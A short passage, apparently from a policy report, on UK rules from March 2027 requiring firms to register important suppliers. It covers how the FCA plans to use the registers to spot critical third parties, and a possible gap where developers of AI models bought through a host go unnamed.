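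From 18 March 2027, many firms will have to keep registers of their important suppliers and submit them to the regulators every year, which should provide better data. The FCA expects to use the registers to identify future CTPs. Like the EU's registers, they could omit developers whose models banks buy through a host, unless the regulators ask firms to name the developer of every model that supports an important service.
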